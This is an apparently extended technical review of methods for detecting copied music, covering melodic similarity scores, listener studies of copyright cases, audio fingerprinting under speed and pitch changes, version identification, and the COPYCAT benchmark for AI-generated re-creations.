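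The program repeats this for every shift in pitch and time, and keeps the highest result. Transposition does not lower the score, but a shift in time lowers it in proportion to the size of the shift, so moving a 16-bar excerpt by four bars multiplies the score by 0.875. Finally, the program multiplies the result by a term that compares how many notes the two excerpts have. With 12 pitch shifts and 256 time steps, one pair of excerpts takes up to 3,072 comparisons. Taking the highest of so many results also raises the scores of unrelated music.

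This 2025 design searches over pitch and time but doesn't stretch durations. If someone rewrote a melody in notes twice as long, most of its notes would fall in the wrong columns and the similarity score would drop sharply. Searching over several duration ratios would fix this, but each ratio would add 3,072 comparisons.

Ji and colleagues tested the measure by pasting one, two, four or eight bars from one song into a 16-bar excerpt of another. They used two collections of pop songs arranged for piano, plus the melodies alone from one of them, and made 4,000 pairs for each amount copied. Average scores rose with the amount copied, and the difference between no copying and one copied bar was statistically significant. But when the program compared two bars at a time, it could no longer distinguish one copied bar from none.

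These results are weaker evidence about plagiarism than they appear. Every pasted passage was an exact copy, so the tests never required the search over keys. With 4,000 pairs per level, even a small difference in averages is statistically significant, and statistical significance doesn't give the rate of false matches at any threshold. Ji and colleagues chose exact copies to keep the experiment controlled and left AI-generated music and real plagiarism cases for later work.

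A variant called SSIMuse-V compares loudness to detect copied performances, and it also separated the levels of copying. Embeddings from CLAP, a model of recorded sound, separated them too, though the scores were close together. Embeddings from MERT, another audio model, did not.

### Which changes matter to listeners

Detectors that compare melodies assume that melody matters most when people judge copying, and courts have often agreed. *MelodySim* (2025) cites a review of 17 music plagiarism lawsuits in which melody clearly took priority, but always together with another feature, usually rhythm. Chords count for less because many pop, rock and folk songs share the same three.

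*Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of melody, rhythm and chords. Hwang and Hwang plan to write five piano tracks of about 30 seconds and alter each of these features by roughly 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%, which gives 64 combinations, or 62 without the untouched and fully altered versions. Each participant would hear 15 pairs, decide whether each is plagiarism and rate the similarity. The paper reports no responses, so it doesn't yet show how much each feature matters.

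The best available evidence comes from real disputes. In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) played the disputed passages to 51 people. Of these, 28 heard the full recordings, while 23 heard only the melodies and separately read the lyrics. The researchers in effect reduced the songs to a canonical form by putting every melody in C, on the same piano sound, and giving the two songs in each case the same tempo.

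They expected judgments of the bare melodies to match the courts' decisions more closely, but listeners agreed with the court 57.9% of the time for full recordings and 57.5% for melodies. Agreement was low partly because listeners were reluctant to find infringement. With the best cut-off, listeners' similarity ratings of the full recordings predicted up to 83% of the rulings. Lyrics alone did no better than chance.

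Yuan and colleagues also tested a program that compares only pitches. It puts both melodies in the same key, gives every note the same length, lines up the two sequences and counts the identical notes:

percent melodic identity = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies

C C D D E E D has the same contour as our tune but shares only two of seven notes with it, or 29%. The best cut-off, 44.6%, matched the court's decision in 30 of 40 cases, or 75%, while always answering "no infringement" would have matched it in 22. The gap between 75% and 83% is only about three cases. The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same 40 cases they scored, so both figures would probably be lower on new disputes.

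The program's scores correlated more strongly with listeners' similarity ratings for the bare melodies (0.77) than for the full recordings (0.41). For example, more than half the notes in George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" matched the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and the court found that he had copied it subconsciously, but people who heard the full recordings rated the songs' similarity below 2 out of 5.

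Changes that the program ignores can also affect listeners' judgments. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Lund (2011) changed the tempo, key or instruments of melodies from two court cases. People's judgments of infringement shifted even though the melodies stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove rhythm by giving every note the same length, but the tunes sounded so strange that the researchers dropped that version from the study. A program can compare pitches without rhythm, but people may not recognise what it compares as the song.

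Outside copyright disputes, melody and rhythm seem about equally important in how similar people find two pieces of music. In *Investigation of perceptual music similarity focusing on each instrumental part* (2025), people chose which of two excerpts was more similar to a third, overall and by features including melody, rhythm and timbre (the character of the sound). For full mixes, the overall choice matched the choice by melody 82.8% of the time, by rhythm 82.0% and by timbre 74.3%.

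People's judgments also depend on whether they are asked about similarity or copying. Batlle-Roca, Melo and Serra (2025), in *Examining melodic similarity across human, computational, and legal perspectives*, had people rate the similarity of songs from real cases and make a forced choice about whether one had copied the other. Court rulings tended to agree with the forced choices, while an automatic audio comparison tool agreed more with the ratings. A threshold tuned on similarity ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what people would call copying.

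Some rulings depend on facts that can't be established by comparing notes. In *Selle v. Gibb*, a case about the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", the melodies were remarkably similar, but the defendants avoided liability because they were very unlikely to have heard the other song.

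## Recognising a recording after changes of speed, pitch or format

The methods for written music start from a list of notes, but a recording doesn't contain one. An audio file stores measurements of a sound wave taken thousands of times a second, and nearly all of those measurements change when someone converts the file to MP3 or re-records it on a phone. Audio fingerprinting can still identify the recording, often from a few seconds of sound. It matches a particular recording, so it usually won't recognise a new performance of the same song.

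### Peaks and pairs of peaks

A fingerprinting program first computes a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency is at each moment. Frequency is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and people hear it as pitch. The program then discards nearly everything except the peaks, which are points louder than their surroundings.

The best-known method comes from Shazam, an app that names the song playing nearby. Avery Wang, who designed the method, published it in 2003. The method links each spectrogram peak to several later ones and makes a hash from each pair's two frequencies and the time gap. A 440 Hz peak one second before a 660 Hz peak gives the hash (440, 660, 1.0). An index lists every hash with the tracks and moments where it occurs.

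A single matching hash is weak evidence that two recordings are the same. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) ran audfprint, an open program of this kind, on nearly 45,000 short speech recordings and got 1.5 million 20-bit hashes. There are only about a million different 20-bit values, so each value occurred more than once on average, even in this small collection.

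The program therefore looks for many matching hashes that place the clip at the same point in a track. If a hash 3 seconds into the clip matches one 63 seconds into a track, and another at 5 seconds matches one at 65, both place the start of the clip 60 seconds into the track. An unrelated track may share some hashes with the clip, but they will place its start at different points.

Compression and noise have little effect on this method. MP3 mostly discards detail that louder sounds hide, and the peaks are the loud sounds. Background noise covers some peaks and adds false ones, but the false ones rarely line up in time. If 70% of the peaks survive, about half the pairs do (0.7² = 0.49), which is usually plenty for a ten-second clip. Altwlkany and colleagues found that audfprint and two neural methods all did well on speech compressed as MP3, with clear differences only at the lowest quality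 they tried.

Some changes of format do much more damage. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested Dejavu, an open program that works like Shazam, on altered ten-second clips of music. It identified the right track for 99% of clips with an added echo and 71% with background noise, but for only 3% of clips compressed with Encodec, which rebuilds the sound with a neural network. It identified only 9% of clips limited to a narrow band of frequencies, as on a telephone, probably because most of the peaks had disappeared.

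### What a change of speed does to a pair

People use "speed" for several different changes. Playing a recording faster shortens the gaps and raises every frequency in the same proportion. Software can also change the tempo while keeping the pitch, which is called time stretching, or change the pitch while keeping the tempo. Each of these changes the example hash in a different way:

| Change | First peak | Second peak | Gap | Frequency ratio |
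|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 Hz | 660 Hz | 1 s | 1.5 |
| Double speed | 880 Hz | 1,320 Hz | 0.5 s | 1.5 |
| Double tempo, same pitch | 440 Hz | 660 Hz | 0.5 s | 1.5 |
| One octave higher, same tempo | 880 Hz | 1,320 Hz | 1 s | 1.5 |

All three changes produce a new hash, so a lookup finds nothing. Changes of speed and tempo also break the timing check. At double speed, for example, each second of the clip covers two seconds of the track, so the matches no longer give the same starting point.

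A recording can still match after a very small change, because programs round the numbers. Suppose a program rounds frequencies to the nearest 20 Hz and gaps to the nearest tenth of a second. Playing the example 1% faster gives 444 and 667 Hz, 0.99 seconds apart, which round to the original hash. Playing it 3% faster gives 453 and 680 Hz, which round to a different hash. A 3% rise in frequency is about half a semitone, and Altwlkany and colleagues found that audfprint's hit rate on speech fell to about 0.1% after a pitch shift of that size.

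A platform could repeat the search at different speeds, as a program can search for written music in all twelve keys. If each search tolerates a change of 1% either way, covering half to double speed takes about 70 searches. If pitch and tempo can change separately, covering the same range for both takes about 70 × 70, or 4,900.

Comparing frequency ratios takes fewer computing resources, because the ratio stays at 1.5 throughout the table. A frequency ratio corresponds to an interval in written music, and 1.5 is almost exactly the seven semitones from C up to G in "Twinkle, Twinkle". But the ratio from a single pair is almost useless for identifying a recording, since any two notes seven semitones apart have the same ratio. A single pair also has only one time gap, so there is no second gap to compare it with.

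### Triplets and quadruples

Panako, a system by Six and Leman, links peaks in triplets because a third peak adds a second time gap. Suppose peaks at 440, 550 and 660 Hz come at 0, 0.25 and 1 second. The second and third peaks have 1.25 and 1.5 times the frequency of the first, and the middle peak comes 25% of the way through the triplet. At double speed, the peaks are at 880, 1,100 and 1,320 Hz and come at 0, 0.125 and 0.5 seconds, so both frequency ratios and the 25% are unchanged. All three numbers also stay the same when only the tempo or only the pitch changes.

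QuadFP, by Sonnleitner and Widmer, uses four peaks and borrows its method from software that identifies the stars in a photograph. Two of the peaks mark opposite corners of a box in the spectrogram. The program records where the other two lie inside the box, as fractions of its width and height. With the 440 and 660 Hz peaks as corners, the 550 Hz peak is 25% of the way across and 50% of the way up. A fourth peak, at 484 Hz and 0.6 seconds, is 60% across and 20% up. Doubling the speed makes the box half as wide and twice as tall, but the four fractions stay the same.

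The size of the box also shows how the clip's speed or pitch has changed. If the box in the clip is half as wide as the stored one and twice as tall, the clip is playing at double speed. Requiring many quadruples to show the same change filters out accidental matches.

A ratio survives a change only if all the peaks in its group do, so larger groups are more fragile. If 70% of the peaks survive an alteration, 49% of the pairs, 34% of the triplets and 24% of the quadruples survive. Short clips also contain fewer groups. *PeakNetFP* (Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Panako found the right song for fewer than a third of queries after an 8% change of tempo, even though the clips were 20 to 60 seconds long.

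QuadFP's designers tested it by searching 100,000 tracks for clips from 300 of them, played at 13 tempos between 70% and 130% of the original. On average, it identified 92.9% of ten-second clips but only 28.1% of 2.5-second clips. The low rate for short clips is a serious weakness for a platform that checks short videos, where a song may play for only a few seconds.

### Neural fingerprints

A neural fingerprint is an embedding of a short piece of audio, typically one second. A network learns to compute it by training on altered copies, much as Choi and colleagues did for written music. In each step, the program takes a batch of clips, makes an altered copy of each, and adjusts the network so that every clip ends up closer to its own copy than to anything else in the batch. Most systems use this measure of error:

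loss = −log( e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + Σ e^(aₖ/τ)) )

*a* is the similarity between a clip and its altered copy, each *a*ₖ is the clip's similarity to another clip in the batch, and τ is a small constant that sets how much differences in similarity matter. The fraction is in effect the probability that the network picks the altered copy as the match. With τ = 0.05 and 100 other clips at a similarity of 0.6, an altered copy at 0.8 gets a probability of 35%, and one at 0.9 gets 80%. Training therefore rewards small gains in similarity when there are many competing clips.

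The formula treats every other clip in the batch as different content, sometimes wrongly. In *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025) examined the training of NAFP, a widely used neural fingerprint also called NeuralFP. They calculated that a batch had an 18% chance of containing two clips from the same track, whose fingerprints the training then pushed apart. Taking only one clip per track made the fingerprints more distinctive.

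Araz and colleagues also made the altered copies more realistic. For example, they added the echo of sounds from before the clip begins, which earlier training had left out. Together, their changes improved identification by 8.3% on artificially degraded music and by 20.9% on recordings made in bars, nightclubs and concert halls. They altered the clips only with noise, room echo and the effect of different microphones, so these gains don't show whether identification also improves after changes of speed.

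PeakNetFP, by Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It takes the 256 loudest peaks in each second, as a traditional program might, and uses a neural network to turn them into the fingerprint. The researchers trained it on time-stretched copies and searched among more than 100,000 tracks. With ten-second clips, it found the right track over 98% of the time at 0.7 to 1.4 times the original tempo, and over 90% of the time from half to double tempo. The researchers' own version of QuadFP was right 3.6% of the time at half tempo, probably because too few quadruples survived.

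NeuralFP, which uses the whole spectrogram, was at most 1.85 percentage points more accurate than PeakNetFP at extreme tempos. PeakNetFP has 100 times fewer parameters and uses an input 11 times smaller, which matters if a phone has to compute the fingerprint. However, PeakNetFP needs clips of at least five seconds to keep its accuracy above 90% at the most extreme tempos.

PeakNetFP describes speed changes ranging from half to double speed, but its test kept the pitch fixed. Simply playing a song twice as fast also raises its pitch by an octave. The paper leaves pitch changes for later work.

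### Tests with music foundation models

Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the company SoundPatrol, tested changes of pitch and tempo together. They took music foundation models, which are large networks trained on music in general, and trained them further on altered copies of clips from a collection of 300,000. They then searched for altered ten-second clips among 5,000 tracks from a different collection. The alterations included tempos from 0.7 to 1.5 times the original and pitch shifts of up to five semitones in either direction. The table gives the percentage of clips for which each method ranked the right track first.

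| Method | Tempo | Pitch | Both | Noise | Narrow band | Encodec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ, a foundation model | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 | 63 | 96 |
| MERT, a foundation model | 100 | 92 | 81 | 87 | 32 | 44 |
| GraFPrint, a neural fingerprint | 58 | 97 | 67 | 90 | 15 | 17 |
| NAFP | 39 | 91 | 55 | 84 | 18 | 10 |
| Dejavu, similar to Shazam | 25 | 91 | 12 | 71 | 9 | 3 |

MuQ gave the best results overall. The column for both changes is the most relevant to songs that people speed up for fun. Playing a song 20% faster also raises its pitch by about three semitones. The tested range extends to five semitones up or down, equivalent to playing a song about a third faster or a quarter slower.

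Dejavu's 91% after a pitch shift is hard to believe. Shifting the pitch moves every peak to a new frequency, so hashes made from pairs of peaks should fail, as they did for audfprint on speech. NAFP and GraFPrint also did better on clips with both pitch and tempo changed than on clips with only the tempo changed, which suggests the alterations were not equally strong in every column. The large gaps between MuQ and the older methods probably hold, but the smaller differences in the table may not.

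NAFP's 39% is also far below its results in the PeakNetFP study, where the same design found over 90% of ten-second clips even at double tempo. For that study, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues trained it on time-stretched copies, while its original training used noise, echo and microphone effects. This probably explains the difference, and it means that a published hit rate depends on the alterations used in training as well as on the design. Altwlkany and colleagues found something similar with another neural method, PTC. On speech, it matched over 90% of clips shifted by half a semitone but only 42% to 53% of those shifted by a whole one, and they suspect that its training included too few pitch changes.

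In a second test, Singh and colleagues joined several altered clips into one query and asked each system to find where every clip came from. Their program takes the individual matches and fits a straight line through them:

time in the track = *a* × time in the query + *b*

The slope *a* gives the speed. If each second of the query covers two seconds of the track, *a* is 2 and the query is playing at double speed. (The paper has this the wrong way round.) Fitting a line makes the timing check work again after a change of speed, because matches that don't fit any line are probably accidental. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines correct and missed identifications, MuQ scored 95.5 when it searched 99 tracks and 87.3 when it searched 953. The larger set also had more queries, so the number of tracks may not explain the whole drop, but scores may be lower still for catalogues with millions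 of songs.

None of the hit rates measures false matches well. In the tests of PeakNetFP, every clip came from a track in the database, and both neural systems always returned a track. An upload filter mostly receives music that is not in its database, so it needs a threshold that lets that music through. When the neural methods returned the wrong speech recording in the tests by Altwlkany and colleagues, it was more likely to have the same speaker than the same words. For PTC after a pitch shift, 29.7% of the wrong matches had the same speaker and none had the same text.

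Neural fingerprints also take more storage. For the speech collection, GraFPrint's fingerprints took up 540 megabytes and audfprint's took up 3.59. Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues add that rights holders are reluctant to share dense data about their music that someone could turn back into sound or use for another purpose. Companies with large catalogues therefore still rely on peak-based fingerprints.

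### Commercial identification and the Suno test

Audible Magic, which sells identification services to online platforms, reported in June 2024 that as much as half of the music on platforms for user-made content has a changed pitch or tempo, and that a significant number of tracks differ by 20% or more. Among the larger changes, sped-up versions are about four times as common as slowed-down ones. Most people who make these changes are probably not trying to evade detection. DJs match the tempos of consecutive songs, TikTok users like faster versions, and one uploader raised a Weezer song by a semitone so that guitarists could play along without retuning. A company that pays royalties still treats all of these as the same recording, so ignoring changes of speed is sensible for that purpose.

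Audible Magic's standard service handles shifts of a few percent. A separate service, Broad Spectrum, covers larger ones, including some far beyond what the company sees in practice. Audible Magic gave no hit rates or false-match rates with this claim, so nobody can compare it with the published systems.

Audible Magic's customers include Suno, whose product generates songs from text or uploaded audio. In Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity*, the two companies announced that Audible Magic's technology would check uploads for recordings that users had no right to use. They did not specify whether Suno would use the standard service or Broad Spectrum.

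In April 2026, Terrence O'Brien of the technology magazine The Verge tested Suno's upload check and reported the results in *Suno is a music copyright nightmare* (2026). He found that uploading a well-known hit unchanged would probably fail. But when he changed a song's speed by far more than a few percent and added some noise, it often got through. He could then undo both changes with Suno's editing tools and use the restored song as the basis for new AI music. He did this with songs by Beyoncé, Black Sabbath and Aqua. Suno declined to comment.

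If Suno was using only the standard service, the result is expected, since the change of speed was outside that service's stated range. If it was using Broad Spectrum, the test would count against Audible Magic's description of that service, though the noise may also have contributed. O'Brien was testing a finished product, so he couldn't separate the effect of the fingerprint from that of Suno's settings, such as the threshold or how much of each upload the program compares.

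Some songs by less famous musicians, including one of O'Brien's own, passed without any alteration. A better fingerprint may not help them, because a program can only match recordings in its database. Artists who are on small labels or distribute their own music are the most likely to be missing.

The lyrics check had a similar weakness to the exact text filters described earlier. It blocked official lyrics pasted in unchanged but let them through after small spelling changes. Comparing words by how they sound would catch many of these changes, but it would also match different words that sound alike.

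Users have also complained about the opposite error, in which the upload check blocks their own recordings as matches for existing works. The blog Jack Righteous (2026) collected reports of this from June, but they are anecdotes, and some of the matches may be correct. For instance, if two musicians use the same stock drum loop, part of their recordings will sound identical, and a fingerprint would correctly match that part even though the songs are different.

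Suno has since described more safeguards. In June, its product chief, Jack Brody, wrote that the company was developing additional methods for fingerprinting and watermarking (quoted in Interspace Music's *Suno CPO Details Platform Integrity Measures Amid Licensing Talks*). By August, in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno named Audible Magic and the lyrics company Musixmatch among those that help it screen uploads. It launched new models in September and will retire all the earlier ones, including those O'Brien used (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*), but changing the model does not by itself improve the check on uploads.

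O'Brien found that Suno appeared to scan a song only when the user uploaded it, and not again after editing or before export. Scanning the edited audio too would be a simple improvement. By then the user has undone the changes that hid the song, so even a basic peak fingerprint could match it. This second scan would not catch what Suno generates from the song. Suno's older models returned nearly the original instrumental arrangement, which a listener would recognise at once, but the audio is newly generated, so its peaks may not line up with those of the original recording.

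## Recognising a song that has been performed or generated anew

When another band records a song, the singer, instruments, key, tempo and room may all differ from the original, so the spectrogram peaks fall in different places and audio fingerprinting fails to match the two recordings. Version identification is the task of recognising the song despite these changes. *Audio-based Musical Version Identification* (Yesiler, Doras and colleagues, 2021) defines a version as any performance of an existing composition, including live recordings, karaoke tracks and remixes. A live recording usually keeps most of the melody but may change the tempo and the order of the sections, while a remix may keep only the melody and lyrics.

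Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, measured how well fingerprints find other versions of a song. They used each of about 116,000 recordings as a query and had every system rank the rest by similarity. They scored the rankings by mean average precision. If a song has two other versions and the system ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, which averages 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all queries, and 1 is perfect. NMFP, a neural fingerprint that some of the same researchers had trained to withstand noise and echo, scored 0.010. CLEWS, a network trained on versions of the same songs, scored 0.628.

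The order reverses when the task is to find the exact recording from an unaltered ten-second clip. NMFP ranked the correct recording first 97.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for CLEWS.

### Matching harmony in any key and at any tempo

Before neural networks became standard, most systems compared chromagrams, the grids with one row per pitch class that Malandro used to deduplicate MIDI files. A recording has no list of notes, so the program measures the energy at each frequency and adds up the energy within each pitch class. Energy at both 440 Hz and 880 Hz goes into the row for A. The result is noisier than a grid made from written notes because a recording also contains overtones and room echo, as *Cross-Modal Music Retrieval and Applications* (2019) points out. A single C on a piano puts some energy into the row for G because one of its overtones has three times its frequency. But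 a chromagram largely ignores the choice of instruments, which a new performance is likely to change.

A program can handle a change of key by comparing all twelve rotations of the grid. The optimal transposition index takes less computation because it picks one rotation in advance, using each song's overall profile. For example, the opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle" has two Cs, three Gs and two As. Five semitones higher, it has two Fs, three Cs and two Ds. Multiplying the two counts for each pitch class and adding the results gives 6, because only C appears in both. Moving the second profile down five semitones gives 2×2 + 3×3 + 2×2 = 17, the highest total of any rotation, so the program compares the songs in that position. This method uses the whole profile, so it should be less fragile than the most-frequent-pitch rule in Chroma-DTW.

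The program can handle a change of tempo with time warping, as Chroma-DTW does, or with local alignment. Local alignment finds the best matching passage wherever it occurs, so it also handles a new introduction or a missing verse. Both methods compare every moment of one song with every moment of the other. At two chroma readings per second, two four-minute songs require 480 × 480, or about 230,000, comparisons, and a search of a million songs requires about 230 billion.

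Chaining, which causes much trouble in deduplication, usually helps here because all versions of one composition belong together. One system that Yesiler and colleagues describe treats two songs as more likely to be versions of each other if both match a third. Combined with alignment, it stayed the most accurate method for more than a decade. Mashups are an exception because each is a version of two songs at once.

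### Embeddings trained on covers

Comparing embeddings is much faster than aligning songs because the program computes the embeddings in advance. Serrà, Araz and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning from Weakly-Labeled Audio Segments for Musical Version Matching*, trained CLEWS on recordings with labels identifying versions of the same song. Its input is a spectrogram with evenly spaced semitones, so transposing a song moves the spectrogram's contents up or down. During training, the program also randomly shifts the pitch and stretches the time.

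The labels apply to whole songs, whereas CLEWS compares 20-second segments, and the chorus of one version shouldn't match the bridge of another. The program therefore chooses which segments to learn from:

1. It cuts two and a half minutes of each recording into eight segments and computes an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each.
2. For two versions of a song, it finds the closest pair of segments, sets both aside, finds the next closest pair, and stops after five. The average of these five distances is the distance between the recordings.
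3. For two different songs, it uses only the closest pair.

Training then pulls versions together and pushes other songs apart by reducing this quantity, where *d* is the distance from step 2 or 3:

loss = mean of d² over versions + log(ε + mean of e^(−5d²) over different songs)

The constant ε is one millionth. For two different songs at distance 1, the exponential is about 0.007, so pushing them further apart lowers the loss. At distance 2 it is about 0.000000002, far below ε, so moving them further apart barely lowers the loss. This matters later, when the distances are meant to separate copies from unrelated songs.

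CLEWS tolerates large changes of pitch and speed. When Araz and colleagues shifted the pitch of their queries by up to an octave or changed their speed to between half and double, often altering the balance of frequencies too, its score fell only from 0.628 to 0.604. Adding noise, echo and distortion cut it to 0.523. Their own model, Fish, trained on versions of the same musical phrase with those disturbances added, scored 0.687, 0.654 and 0.612 on the same three tests.

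Short clips are harder to match. When Araz and colleagues had Fish compare ten-second segments instead of twenty-second ones, its score on a smaller test collection fell from 0.780 to 0.529. With ten-second segments, it found some version of the right song for 99.6% of clips but the exact recording for only 92.7%. A platform that pays the songwriter and the owner of the recording separately would therefore still want a fingerprint to identify the recording.

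Training data also affects how well a model recognises new versions of a song. In *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild*, Hachmeier, Araz and colleagues (2026) retrained CLEWS on a collection expanded with unofficial YouTube versions, such as amateur covers and lessons. Its score on unofficial versions rose from 0.816 to 0.842, while its score on official releases fell from 0.793 to 0.781.

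### Matching the words

Many covers change the music a lot but keep the same words. *Leveraging Whisper Embeddings for Audio-based Lyrics Matching* (Mancini, Serrà and colleagues, 2025) presents WEALY, which compares lyrics without a written transcript. It runs a song through the speech recogniser Whisper and takes the network's internal values just before it selects each word. A second network, trained on versions of the same songs, turns these values into one embedding for the song.

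WEALY scored 0.640 on SHS100K, a standard collection of covers, against 0.508 for a method that transcribed the lyrics and compared the meaning of the text. CLEWS scored 0.876 on the same collection. Adding the two systems' distances, with WEALY's multiplied by 1.5, raised the score to 0.912, which suggests that each finds versions the other misses. But WEALY doesn't work on instrumentals, and it should fail on a parody with new words.

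### How COPYCAT tests generated copies

*Music Plagiarism Detection* (2026) points out that a plagiarist, unlike someone covering a song, may take only a few bars or only the tune. A generator adds another difficulty because it can keep a song's harmony while replacing all of its sound. In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) built the COPYCAT benchmark to test whether CLEWS and WEALY still work in these cases.

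They started from 70 pairs of songs that they describe as plagiarism allegations. That is slightly too strong. Go (2025), in *Real-World Music Plagiarism Detection with Music Segment Transcription System*, who collected the pairs, also included remakes, acknowledged influences and a few coincidental similarities. Koutsikos and colleagues cut 1,219 segments of 20 seconds around the passages that Go had marked as similar, then used three open generators to remake them:

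- MusicGen received a segment's chromagram and generated new music from it.
- AudioLDM 2 used the segment's sound as a reference.
- MGE-LDM kept one part (the drums, the bass or the melodic instruments) and generated the rest.

The researchers also gave each generator a random text prompt for an unrelated style and mixed the original singing back into the result. They then made ten more variants of the originals, the human versions and the AI re-creations, shifting the pitch by two or four semitones or changing the tempo by up to 10%.

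This gave 113,690 pairs that should match and 236,964 that should not. About a third of the pairs that should not match are random, a third are the closest wrong matches among segments altered in the same way, and a third are the closest wrong matches overall. But all 350,654 pairs come from the same 70 pairs of songs.

The simplest detector measures the distance between two CLEWS embeddings and declares a match below a threshold. Koutsikos and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F0.5, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* and gives more weight to precision, because a false accusation of plagiarism is costly:

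F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

They compared this detector with a trained classifier, explained below.

| Kind of copy | Pairs | Threshold: precision | Threshold: recall | Threshold: F0.5 | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall | Classifier: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, shifted | 12,190 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 0.965 | 87.2% | 99.3% | 0.894 |
| Human versions | 3,757 | 98.0% | 30.6% | 0.680 | 97.3% | 86.5% | 0.949 |
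| Human versions, shifted | 37,570 | 97.7% | 27.4% | 0.645 | 97.2% | 83.1% | 0.940 |
| AI re-creations | 5,472 | 84.3% | 15.0% | 0.438 | 75.1% | 56.5% | 0.705 |
| AI re-creations, shifted | 54,701 | 79.0% | 10.3% | 0.339 | 72.0% | 50.0% | 0.662 |
| All | 113,690 | 92.8% | 26.0% | 0.612 | 84.2% | 67.7% | 0.803 |

The threshold catches nearly every original that has only been shifted in pitch or tempo, but very few AI re-creations. It also misses about 70% of the human versions, even though CLEWS was trained on human versions. Many of these segments probably share only a tune or a few bars with the original, and the threshold is strict because it was chosen to favour precision. Shifted AI re-creations make up 48% of the copies, so the overall scores depend heavily on the mix of copy types.

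WEALY did worse, with an overall F0.5 of 0.435, and the best combination of the two distances that the researchers found gave it no weight. This is surprising given the gain that Mancini and colleagues found, especially as the AI re-creations contain the original singing. One likely reason is that 20 seconds of a song has only a few dozen words. Mancini and colleagues trained WEALY on long stretches of lyrics and found that shorter ones carried too little context.

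### Why the distances stop being useful

Koutsikos and colleagues plotted the CLEWS distance against the strength of the pitch or tempo change. Shifted originals stayed well below the threshold. Human versions and the output of MGE-LDM, which keeps part of the recording, were close to the threshold. The output of MusicGen and AudioLDM 2 was far above it, and shifting the pitch or tempo of that output made almost no difference because the distance was already close to its maximum.

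CLEWS's training formula probably contributes to this. It stops rewarding extra distance once two songs are well apart, so unrelated songs tend to end up within a limited range of distances. A re-creation in that range looks like an unrelated song, and loosening the threshold to include it would also let in many false matches.

Comparing two songs by a single distance also discards information. Suppose an embedding had only four coordinates, and an AI re-creation differed from the original by 2, 2, 0 and 0, while an unrelated song differed by 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets of differences add up to 4, so no threshold on the total can separate the two songs. A classifier given the four differences separately can learn that agreement in the last two coordinates indicates a copy.

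Koutsikos and colleagues trained such a classifier, built from many small decision trees, on the absolute difference in each coordinate. With all 1,024 CLEWS coordinates it reached an F0.5 of 0.811. The final version uses the 512 coordinates that vary most plus 24 summary features, including WEALY distances. It scores 0.803 and takes roughly half as long to train. With only the 24 summary features, the classifier scored 0.617, barely better than the threshold, so nearly all the gain comes from the separate coordinates.

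Despite this gain, the classifier does worse than the threshold on shifted originals, the easy cases, where precision fell from 96.9% to 87.2%. A platform could run the threshold first and use the classifier only on what remains, though the researchers didn't test this.

### A shortcut in the data

An earlier version of the classifier scored 0.853, but this score was misleading because the inputs included five flags recording whether a program had detected singing in the segments. A classifier given only these flags, and no information about the music, scored 0.836, higher than the final model.

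The flags were correlated with the kind of alteration, so the classifier could guess a pair's category without comparing the songs. Part of the reason is probably that each shifted or AI-made copy inherited its flag from the original, so two segments with different flags were unlikely to be a copy and its source.

Koutsikos and colleagues deserve credit for finding this and removing the flags, since they could easily have published the better number. Some of the shortcut may remain, because the CLEWS coordinates could also reflect whether someone is singing. Testing the classifier only on pairs with the same flag would show how much remains.

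### Why the tool is only for triage

Koutsikos and colleagues propose using the classifier to pick out cases for expert review, and they call its output a technical judgment of similarity, not a legal one. The results support that caution, since the classifier misses half of the shifted AI re-creations and more than a quarter of the matches it declares in that category are false. That share would be higher on a platform where copies are rare, as calculated in a later section. An expert can also consider what the score leaves out, such as whether the shared passage is a stock chord progression.

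The labels are another reason for caution, because the researchers count an AI re-creation as a copy based on how they made it and report no listening test of whether it still resembles the original. The audio given to a generator sometimes has little effect on its output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, gave the open generator ACE-Step a different backing track and found that the harmony of its output barely followed the change. Some of the copies the detector missed may therefore be music that no listener would call a copy.

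### Commercial generators and independent songs

COPYCAT includes no output from Suno or Udio, the best-known commercial generators. Koutsikos and colleagues explain that these systems lack an interface for generating from a reference recording, although The Verge's test showed that Suno accepts uploaded songs. The omission matters because a Munich court ruled in July 2026 that Suno's models had memorized and reproduced six protected works, though the judgment is not final. Few developers measure whether their systems reproduce training songs, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026).

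Results on commercial systems could be better or worse. The cross-validation kept variants of the same original together, so the classifier was never tested on songs it had trained on. But it did train on output from all three generators, and may have learned how they typically distort a recording. Training on two generators and testing on the third would show whether the method works on a new one. Commercial systems also usually generate their own singing, whereas COPYCAT's re-creations contain the original voice, which may make them easier to recognise.

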